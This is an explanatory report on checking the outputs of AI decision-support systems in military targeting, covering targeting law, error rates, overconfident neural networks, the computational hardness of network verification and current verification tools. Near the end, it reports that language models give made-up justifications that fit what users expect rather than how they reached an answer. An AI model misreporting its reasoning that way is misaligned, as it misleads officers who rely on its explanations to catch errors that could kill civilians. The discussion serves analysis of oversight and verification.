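# Verifying the outputs of heuristic AI systems in military decision support, and what research on human-machine interaction can add

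## Heuristic AI in military decisions and what it means to verify an output

Military staffs use AI decision-support systems to work through more surveillance footage, intercepted signals and written reports than people could review. These systems are software that analyses data and gives a person a classification, ranking, summary or proposed action, but leaves the decision to that person. Most current systems use trained neural networks, which usually give good answers, but the way they work does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Output verification means checking a particular answer before anyone acts on it. It is most needed in targeting, because a wrong answer can get civilians killed and the law of armed conflict requires attackers to check what they are about to hit.

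### Heuristics, proofs and trained models

A heuristic is a method that usually gives a good answer but does not guarantee one. For example, a driver crossing an unfamiliar region might always choose the road that points most directly at the destination. This rule takes almost no effort and often works, but it sometimes leads to a river without a bridge. A shortest-path algorithm instead records the best distance found so far to each junction and stops only when no unexplored road could improve the result. Mathematicians have proved that this method returns the shortest route on the map, so if the programmers coded it correctly, nobody needs to check each route separately. The proof applies only to the map, however, so if a flood has destroyed a bridge that the map still shows, the algorithm may return a route that crosses it.

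Navigation devices use procedures of this family. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) classes them as "symbolic" AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Explicit rules work poorly on raw measurements. Nobody has managed to write down rules for recognizing a truck in a grid of pixels, so engineers let a program fit them from examples.

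In outline, engineers build a truck detector by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. They turn each training image into a list of numbers, one or three per pixel, and pair it with the answer "truck" or "no truck". A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs differ as little as possible from those answers. The engineers then freeze the parameters, and the function takes any new image x and returns an estimate of p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the image x. If the estimate for "truck" is above a threshold, say 0.8, the software draws a box and writes "truck". A language model does much the same with text. It takes the words so far and returns a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks a word, adds it and runs the model again.

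Stadelmann and colleagues show the weakness with a toy example in which a model is fitted to only 11 slightly noisy points from the curve y = x². Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve follows the true one. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the fitted curve and it moves away from the true one, yet the model still returns a value for every x in the gap, and that value looks like any other. Engineers cannot work out from theory how often this will happen, so they measure accuracy on examples held back from training and assume that new cases will resemble the old ones.

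Small error rates also add up. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right on 95% of image patches and needs 30 patches to cover one item. If errors on different patches are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. If errors cluster, for example because bad lighting affects a whole item, fewer items will contain a mistake, but the error rate per item will still be higher than the rate per patch.

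The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contrasts older, rule-based systems, which always return the same output for the same input, with machine-learning systems, which work on probabilities. An image classifier with frozen parameters also normally returns the same score for the same image, so repeatability does not quite separate the two. They differ in where the rule comes from. Officers and engineers can read and argue about a rule that a person wrote, but a trained network's rule is spread over parameters that nobody wrote and nobody can read in that way.

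### What the systems put out

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the work of decision-support systems into describing, predicting and recommending. One system may do all three.

The simplest output is an object detection, which consists of a box on a video frame, a label and a score. Anyone who can see the frame can compare the label with the picture. Other systems attach scores to people or buildings. Blanchard and Bruun explain that software may flag a person as a possible target because data on that person's habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines reports that Israeli forces have used such systems, including Lavender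 and the Gospel, to identify and nominate targets. A photograph cannot verify a person's score, because the score is an inference about who that person is.

US officials say that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System processes about 6 million pages a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). To check a summary of such material, a reader has to go back to the documents, which is the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was given a riddle stating outright that a surgeon was a boy's father and asking how the two were related. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the right answer to a much better-known riddle that appears in many versions on the web. Newer models may well get this one right, but it illustrates an important type of error, in which a fluent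 answer that is likely given the training data contradicts the text it is meant to be about.

Recommendations are the hardest outputs to check. The ICRC describes a hypothetical system that reports an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and advises a strike with long-range artillery. The 85% could refer to the vehicle's type, its allegiance, the threat it poses, or all three together. The advice to strike has no percentage, and whether it is the "best" course depends on what the commander wants to achieve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models do not exist. Gunners can compute where a shell will land, but no amount of data will remove all uncertainty about what the enemy battalion will do tomorrow.

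### Ground truth and the two ways to be wrong

Ground truth is the actual state of affairs against which people judge an output. The detector produces a false positive when it marks a truck where there is none, and a false negative when it leaves a real truck unmarked. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 will usually reduce false positives and add false negatives. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error as long as some trucks score lower than some things that are not trucks.

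Whether a false positive or a false negative is more dangerous depends on what the system looks for. A false positive from a system that detects enemy fighters can make a civilian a target. If the system checks for civilians near a target, a false negative is more dangerous because the staff then plans the strike as if no civilians were there, which can get them killed.

In war, ground truth is often hard to obtain, even afterwards. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship carried nuclear components for Iran. A boarding party can check such a claim by opening the containers, but a missile may destroy the evidence, and the attacker may never reach the site.

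### From the sensor to the commander

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees at the edge of a village. The video arrives with the drone's position and the time. An operator could check both at this point, because any mistake in them carries into every later step. A neural network then processes the frames, draws a box around the truck, labels it "military truck" and gives it a score of 0.83. Early military users of Maven saw its detections in the programs they already used to watch drone footage, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An analyst who has the label and the picture on one screen can check the label by looking, but only as far as the picture shows what the object is.

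Next the software turns the box into coordinates and merges it with other data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven takes in video, imagery, radar and radio signals, tags each object with a location, and sorts friend from enemy and civilian. The label now contains much more information than before. Pixels can show a truck but seldom who is using it, so an analyst has to check the word "enemy" against another source, perhaps an intercepted call or an informant, and the coordinates against a second sensor. The second source must also be independent. If an intelligence report on the truck rests on the same detection, the staff is counting one piece of evidence twice.

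The truck then becomes a nominated target. Staff officers can compare its position with a list of protected sites, estimate the harm to people nearby and choose a weapon, and Maven also has a tool that recommends weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a trade-press article on the Pentagon's chief AI officer, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. Such an interface could keep the original frame one click away at every stage, or it could show the commander only an icon, a coordinate and a proposed munition, without the 0.83. The commander can ask for the frame, order another pass by the drone, or wait. Between approval and impact, the truck may drive off or children may gather around it, and whoever is still watching can still call off the strike. Damage assessment afterwards comes too late to protect the people at the trees,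 but it can correct the system's record.

### Checking an output, checking a system, checking the question

The checks along this path all concern one truck. System verification tests whether the detector as a whole meets its stated requirements, such as finding 95% of trucks in daylight footage of open country. A detector can meet that requirement and still be wrong about the truck under the trees, because the requirement allows some misses and covers only open country. A correct answer about this truck is also only one data point about the detector's overall performance.

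Both kinds of check need a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. The specification can itself be the wrong one, and software engineers call checking for this "validation." Lecture slides from UC Irvine, using definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, express verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

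Suppose the specification counts an output as correct if the vehicle is a certain model of army truck, and the army has sold hundreds of its old trucks to farmers. The detector can then identify a farmer's truck correctly and pass every test against its specification, yet still point to a civilian. The same problem existed before AI. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, cites a Human Rights Watch investigation which found that US forces in Iraq in 2003 used intercepts of satellite phones to locate enemy leaders. An intercept can locate a phone correctly while its owner is somewhere else.

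### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military, and that they are neither civilians nor civilian objects nor under special protection. This duty applies to the target, not the software, so a commander who ignores the AI output and sends a scout may satisfy it. But once an output is part of the reason for believing that a target is military, verifying the target includes checking that output.

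Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, reads the duty to verify targets as one of conduct, not result. Attackers need not be right every time, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available to them, get more information when in doubt, and not bomb on mere suspicion. The state is responsible for a negligent mistake but not for one made in good faith after all feasible precautions. If time passes between the decision and the attack, attackers need to update their information. Article 57 also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

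It is less clear how sure the commander must be. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single fixed threshold of certainty for all attacks, so no confidence score can serve as a legal pass mark. What counts as "feasible" also varies. Algeria's declaration on joining the Protocol, as published by WIPO, ties the word to the circumstances and to the information and means available at the time. On that reading, a force with better equipment has to do more. If a drone can make a second pass in two minutes and there is no urgency, it is hard to call that pass infeasible. The same reasoning can favour using AI, which may be among the most effective means a force has. The ICRC accepts such aids but thinks relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the obligation, and it wants users to be able to check the output against another source.

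The difference between checking systems and checking outputs also appears in the law. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor wrote that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because they fail in a few. This is a standard for a system, and Quéguiner insists that it does not rule out finding a violation in a single case.

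Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications by June 2025, but the United States signed the treaty and never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Quéguiner argues that the treaty's duty to verify restated existing law, in which case it would also bind these states. He notes, however, that the ICRC's own commentary on the Protocol had described the requirement as new.

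### A person between the output and the weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before it causes harm. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk of harm direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision-support systems.

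Whether a system supports decisions or acts as an autonomous weapon can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. It can also depend on working conditions. If a system produces recommendations faster than anyone can examine them, its operators approve them in name only, and Blanchard and Bruun regard such a system as an autonomous weapon in practice. Automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, also weakens human control. Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems do more than help people decide, since a system that selects and nominates targets shapes the decision before the commander has seen anything. At a hearing in Washington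 in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

So the officer can stop a false output only with evidence other than the output itself, enough time to examine it, and the authority to say no. The ICRC adds that the design of the systems can make this harder. When one system merges several steps of analysis that people used to carry out separately, the officer no longer judges the vehicle, its allegiance and the surroundings one by one, and may only be able to decide whether to rely on the system.

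## Why there is no general method for verifying an output

A general method for verifying outputs would determine whether any given answer from any AI system is correct before anyone acts on it. No such method exists. Researchers give several reasons: many outputs have no specification to check them against, trained models return answers even for inputs unlike anything in their training data, people in war learn the truth late or never, and some questions about neural networks take too long to compute. These reasons differ in strength, and none applies to every output.

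Suppose a staff asks one AI system to schedule 12 transport aircraft that supply five airfields, and to judge whether a man filmed outside a house is a combatant. A short program can check the schedule. An aircraft that burns 2 tonnes of fuel an hour, flies for 4 hours and must land with 1.5 tonnes in reserve needs 9.5 tonnes at take-off, so a schedule that loads 9 tonnes fails. The program checks that every flight has enough fuel, that each aircraft has enough time on the ground between flights, and that each airfield has enough parking spaces. It finishes in well under a second and needs no information about how the AI system arrived at the schedule.

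No calculation can check whether a program has correctly identified a man outside a house as a fighter. A fighter and a farmer may wear similar clothes and carry similar long bundles past similar houses. If nothing in the video clips shows the difference between them, any program that works only from the clips will give the same answer for both men and be wrong about one of them. The same problem applies to a second program that checks the answer using the same clip, and to an officer who watches it again. Only new evidence can tell the men apart, such as a view of the open bundle, an intercepted call or a report from someone who knows them.

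### Outputs without a specification

Chip designers routinely use formal verification, in which a program proves that a design meets its specification or finds a case where it does not. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the method needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a precise statement of the property to prove. They ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects for a self-driving car, but do not offer one. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing a formal specification for this kind of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

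*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives an example of a possible specification, a logical formula for a pedestrian that requires two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head. A shop-window dummy satisfies this formula, but a woman behind a parked car with only her head showing does not. Extra clauses could fix some of these cases, but the formula uses terms like "leg", while the input is a grid of pixel values. Somebody would first have to write a formula for a leg in pixels, which is no easier than writing one for a pedestrian.

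Checking an output can be as hard as producing it. To confirm that a car has detected every pedestrian in an image, a checker has to know how many there are and where they stand. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that anyone who could extract this information from the image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem. A flight schedule is easier to check than to produce, because finding a good one can take a long search, while checking a finished one takes a few sums per flight.

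A command post is harder to specify than a pedestrian. A building is a command post because people inside it direct military operations, which may leave no trace in an image. A formula might require antennas on the roof, guards at the door and military vehicles outside, but a television station in wartime can have all three, and a command post in a cellar may have none. "Combatant" is hard to specify for the same reason. Whether a man is a combatant depends on what he belongs to or does, and his appearance is only a clue.

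Seshia and colleagues reply to this argument by proposing to specify the behaviour of the whole system and leave the recognition module without a specification. A self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from every object, and engineers can state that rule precisely without defining a pedestrian. Some military rules work the same way. A program can check that a proposed aim point lies at least 500 metres from every site on a list of hospitals, whatever the AI system took the target to be. But such a rule can only reject bad proposals. An aim point far from any hospital may still be a family's house. The requirement "this strike will not kill civilians" is clear enough, but checking it beforehand requires knowing who is in the house.

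Girard-Satabin and colleagues take another approach to the problem, using simulators. A simulator generates each image from settings such as the number and positions of pedestrians, so the contents of each image are known exactly. They include the simulator in the mathematical problem and prove properties for every image it could generate, rather than testing only a sample. They demonstrate this on a toy version of a self-driving car's vision system. The proof covers only simulated pedestrians, so its value for a real street depends on how well they match real people. Simulated combatants would match real ones less well, because a programmer would have to decide in advance what distinguishes a combatant from a civilian.

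Even the aircraft schedule is only as safe as the rules the checker applies, and those rules can be wrong, as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) also warns. Using AI to write the rules adds another risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans for AI agents, and finds that translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. Suppose a planner asks for 90 minutes on the ground between flights, but the translated rule requires 90 minutes from one take-off to the next. The checker will then approve a schedule in which an aircraft takes off again before it has landed. However, anyone who reads the rule can find this mistake, and a single correction applies to every later schedule.

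### Answers far from the training data

The curve that Stadelmann and colleagues fitted to 11 points returned values across a wide gap in the data, with nothing to mark them as guesses. A classifier also returns a confidence score, but that score can rise on inputs unlike the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common type of network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

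Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU computes max(0, x), which means that it passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If someone takes an input and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the scores grow along straight lines, usually with different slopes, so the gap between them grows without limit. Suppose the scores for "truck" and "no truck" are 0.2α and 0.1α. The network converts scores into probabilities with the formula

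p(truck) = e^(0.2α) / (e^(0.2α) + e^(0.1α)).

At α = 10 this gives 73%, and at α = 100 it gives 99.995%, although the input is now ten times further out and resembles the training data even less. Hein and colleagues show that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that normally trained networks should meet.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Experiments on real data are more encouraging. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar material, such as sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs. As the inputs became stranger, the outputs generally moved closer to a single constant answer, which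 was often near the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a detector trained on images of which 20% show trucks, that guess would be a probability of about 20% for "truck". Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals inside the network, so fixed constants in the network dominate the result.

So a network sometimes does show signs of guessing. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the cautious pattern will appear. A network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs also depends on its design. Hein and colleagues prove that an older type, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data, and *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a modern design with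 a similar guarantee. A high score from an ordinary network does not show that the input is familiar, although a low score may well mean that it is unfamiliar.

Measures of unfamiliarity also cannot catch errors that occur when a familiar input has changed its meaning. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that identifies a site as a hostile target with high confidence because it closely matches sites from earlier fighting. Since the system was trained, however, the same pattern of activity has come to indicate civilian logistics. Kang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. In war, that relation can change within days, for example when fighters leave a warehouse and an aid agency moves in.

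None of this matters much for the aircraft schedule. Even if the system has never handled a problem with five airfields and a closed runway, and its plan is little better than a guess, the checking program will still find the flight that is half a tonne short of fuel.

### Facts that come late, or not at all

A commander who cannot verify an answer from the data may still be able to find out whether it is true. For the schedule, the commander can mostly do this by asking. The checking program relies on a table of fuel stocks and runway lengths, which may be out of date. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even about their own forces, partly because some units in the field have poor communications. But the people at the airfield want headquarters to know how much fuel they have, and a radio call is usually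 enough to find out.

Enemy fighters have good reason to hide their status. Probasco and colleagues point out that an adversary tries hardest to conceal its most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with. Developers therefore have few examples to train a system on, and analysts have few confirmed cases to compare a new output with. Some adversaries also deceive actively, and each successful detection gives them a reason to change the behaviour the detector relies on. If an army learns that drones look for a certain type of truck, it can move its ammunition in bread vans and park empty trucks where the drones will find them.

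Such shifts also happen without an enemy. Probasco and colleagues recall that models for shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also show overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany, which look so different that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in the other two. Engineers can correct for this once they have labelled examples from the new place, but if it is behind enemy lines, they may have to wait until the fighting is over to get them.

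Slow change can be harder to notice than sudden change. Stadelmann and colleagues give the hypothetical example of software that flags unusual behaviour. It reports sharp departures from the normal pattern, but a gradual shift in movements or radio traffic may never trigger an alert, even though it would worry an experienced analyst. When there is no alert, nobody normally sends a patrol to check that nothing has happened.

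When a system makes a prediction, the ground truth does not exist yet. Probasco and colleagues use the example of a fair coin. After enough tosses one can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50%, but this does not help predict the next toss. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that an enemy battalion will attack tomorrow. If the battalion attacks, 60% may have been right or far too low, and if it does not, 60% may still have been right. A long series of similar forecasts could show whether the system's percentages are sound, but there are rarely enough similar cases in war. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics.

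The force of this argument varies from case to case, depending on what evidence the staff can get and what getting it requires. Another drone pass may show children climbing out of the truck. A patrol may be able to search the house, and prisoners sometimes give information. Gathering such evidence takes time and equipment and involves risk. Where the staff can accept these demands, an output that no formula could verify may still be easy to check. The evidence can also be wrong, and an enemy who plants decoys to fool a camera may also feed false rumours to an informant.

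### Properties that are hard to compute

Sometimes engineers can state exactly what they want from a network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The inputs are numbers with a clear meaning, such as the speed and course of the drone and of an approaching aircraft, and the outputs are advice such as "turn right" or "clear of conflict". Engineers can therefore ask whether the network ever advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

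Answering this means searching infinitely many situations. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or returns zero, and fixing which units do which turns the whole network into a simple linear function that standard methods can analyse quickly. But each of the networks has 300 such units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues argued that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly confirm a dangerous situation once someone has found it, by running the network on it. But a fast method for deciding in every case whether such a situation exists would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists.

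The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle has n conditions of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a statement or its negation, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when all are false. A network can compute this with a single ReLU unit. It then adds up the results for all n conditions, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether the network's output can reach n would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

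*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. That proof did not show, for instance, that a dangerous input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits, and its way of forcing inputs to behave like 0 or 1 did not fully work. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide, if they have enough layers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem is still NP-complete with fixed precision, where numbers are rounded as they are on real computers.

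The results are worse for transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether there is any input that is accepted by a given transformer encoder, a component that reads a whole text at once. This question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. If the encoder computes with rounded numbers, a program can answer it in principle, but in some settings the problem is provably harder than any NP-complete one.

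These results all describe the worst case. Katz and colleagues settled most of the properties they tried, though their program ran out of time on some, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes easy when only a few units are non-linear. The results also concern a network's behaviour over a range of inputs, whereas output verification concerns a single answer. Running a network on one input is fast, but the result may be false, which is the difficulty in the case of the man outside the house. Even an instant answer to every question about the network's mathematics would not reveal what is in his bundle. Computational hardness is a serious obstacle to verifying systems, but it explains little about why single outputs in targeting are so difficult to check.

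### Human analysts and better models

One objection is that people have the same problem. An experienced analyst who watches the clip and concludes that the man is a fighter cannot prove it, and nobody can read the rule she used from her brain. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that experts tend to be overconfident, stick too closely to first impressions and judge similar cases differently, and that stress makes them worse. They also accept that an AI system may do better than the average person on a given task. The lack of proof alone does not distinguish AI outputs from the human intelligence reports that armies have always used.

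An AI system's errors, however, spread differently from those of human analysts. If 100 analysts at different posts each misjudge some clips, they will mostly misjudge different ones, although they will share some mistakes because of common training. If 100 posts use copies of a network that mistakes a certain farm tool for a rifle, all the copies will tend to make that error whenever the tool appears in a similar view. An officer who calls another post for a second opinion will then hear the same wrong answer and may take it for confirmation.

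In the 30-image example from Stadelmann and colleagues, the chance of at least one error depends heavily on whether errors occur together. Their figure of 78.5% holds only if errors are independent, an assumption they do not state. At 95% accuracy per image, a set contains 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If errors always occurred together, 5% of sets would be wrong on every image and the rest would have no errors. If errors were spread as evenly as possible, every set would contain one or two. The chance of at least one error can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Stadelmann and colleagues overstate the risk when they conclude that one should expect a wrong overall result from every use of the system, because even by their own figure about one set in five has no errors.

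When a drone films the same truck 30 times, the frames show the same trees in the same light and are analyzed by the same network, so if the network is wrong about one frame, it will probably be wrong about most of them. A majority vote over the 30 frames would almost never be wrong if the errors were independent, but because they are not, the 30 frames can provide little more evidence than one. A report from someone standing next to the truck may be better evidence than all 30.

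People also know roughly how other people fail. An officer expects more mistakes at the end of a night shift or when the footage is blurred, and asks for a second look. AI systems can fail on cases that any person would get right, as the language model did with the surgeon who was the boy's father, so an officer's sense of when to be suspicious may not help. She can ask a language model for its reasons, as she would an analyst, but Probasco and colleagues warn that these models make up justifications that fit what the user expects and do not reflect how they reached the answer.

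Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy per image from 95% to 99% lowers the chance of at least one error in 30 images from 78.5% to 26%, and 99.9% accuracy lowers it to 3%. But armies buy these systems to process more material. Over 1,000 images, 99.9% accuracy still gives a 63% chance of at least one error, and users cannot tell from the accuracy figure which images the system got wrong.

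An average can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of images of open ground and on 59% of images of vehicles under trees, and one image in ten shows a vehicle under trees. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%. An officer who relies on that figure when looking at a truck under trees is trusting a detector that is right only 59% of the time on such images. Human analysts' averages hide similar differences, and good commanders learn which analyst to trust on which subject. With a new model, they have to learn this again after every update.

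### What depends on the task

The staff in the opening example used the same system for both jobs, but they could verify only the schedule and not the claim about the man, so the difference cannot lie in the model alone. It would remain if a program of handwritten rules replaced the network. Suppose the program marks anyone who has called a certain number twice as a combatant. An officer can read that rule and confirm that the program applied it correctly, but she still does not know whether the man is a combatant or the fighter's brother. The choice of model affects what people can check, but the task determines what evidence would verify the output.

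Military outputs fall between these two extremes, and it is useful to ask of each one what a check would require.

| Output | What a check requires | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A flight schedule | Written rules and current data on aircraft and airfields | The plan satisfies the rules |
| The label "truck" on a video frame | A clear view of the frame | The object looks like a truck |
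| A summary of 400 reports | The 400 reports and time to read them | The summary matches the reports, which may be false |
| "This building is a command post" | Fresh evidence of what people do inside | The claim is well supported for now |
| "This person is a combatant" | Fresh evidence of what the person does or belongs to | The claim is well supported for now |
| "A 60% chance of attack tomorrow" | Many similar forecasts and their outcomes | The system's past percentages were sound |

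Many real outputs combine several of these. A recommendation to strike a truck with a particular missile implies that the truck is within range, that the blast will not reach the nearby clinic, that the coordinates are correct and that the driver is a fighter. A program can check the range and estimate the blast from the missile's data, and another sensor can confirm the coordinates. If the staff checks these claims separately, it can get through most of them quickly and spend the remaining time on whether the driver is a fighter. If the system presents them as one recommendation with a single score, an officer who sees that the range and coordinates are right may also become more confident that the driver is a fighter, although neither is evidence of who he is.

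## Formal proofs, checkable certificates and runtime limits

Engineers can get guarantees about some parts of an AI system's work. They can prove that a network's output stays within certain bounds, require a certificate with each answer (extra information that lets a simple, trusted procedure confirm the answer), or add a simple program that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. None of these methods guarantees in general that an answer is true, so anyone who relies on one has to know exactly what it covers.

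### Proving that a label is stable

A network that labels a truck correctly may change its answer when a few pixels get slightly brighter. Most work on proving properties of networks concerns this weakness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x₀ by at most ε. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many inputs to try. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, and if each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

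A proof covers all the variants at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a toy network takes the brightness of two patches in an image, x1 and x2, and computes

y = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5.

The network outputs "truck" if y is above zero and "no truck" otherwise. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, the difference is 0.5, so y = 0.5 and the label is "truck". To find out what happens when both inputs vary, we can track their ranges through the network, a method called interval bound propagation.

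| Quantity | Inputs vary by ±0.1 | Inputs vary by ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| max(0, x1 − x2) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| y | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

The difference is lowest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest. With changes of up to 0.1, y stays above zero, so the label cannot flip. It can flip with changes of up to 0.2, since y falls to −0.3 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5, as the table shows. The limit is 0.125, where y reaches exactly zero.

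This calculation does not depend on what object the image shows. If the two patches belong to a farmer's tractor, the network still computes y = 0.5 and the table stays the same, so the proof shows that a wrong label is stable. Local robustness is therefore not evidence that the object is a truck, although it does protect against sensor noise and against an enemy who makes small changes to the image.

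In larger networks the ranges often come out too wide. If x lies between 0.7 and 0.9, then x − x is always zero, but interval calculation treats the two x's as separate and returns −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows from layer to layer until the final range includes both labels, although no real input would change the answer. Better tools track formulas instead of numbers, so that x − x cancels out. They also split the problem into smaller ranges. Treating 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9 separately narrows the range for x − x to −0.1 to 0.1, and further splits narrow it again. However, each split adds cases to examine, and the computational hardness of the general problem shows up in this growing number of cases.

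### What current tools can handle

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In the latest round, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 8 teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round contained 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the formula-carrying method with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

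The smaller networks include the 45 for collision avoidance that Katz and colleagues studied, with about 13,000 parameters each. Some verification problems on these networks originally took days, and the competition now allows just under two minutes for each. The largest network is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

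Parameter counts make the field look more advanced than it is. The competition's image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues explain that the team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The competition's version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full HD video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. For one set of text problems, its proposers used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. The competing tools verify only a small classifier with 128 hidden units that takes those numbers as input, not the language model itself. Models that summarise intelligence reports have billions of parameters, far more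 than any network in the competition.

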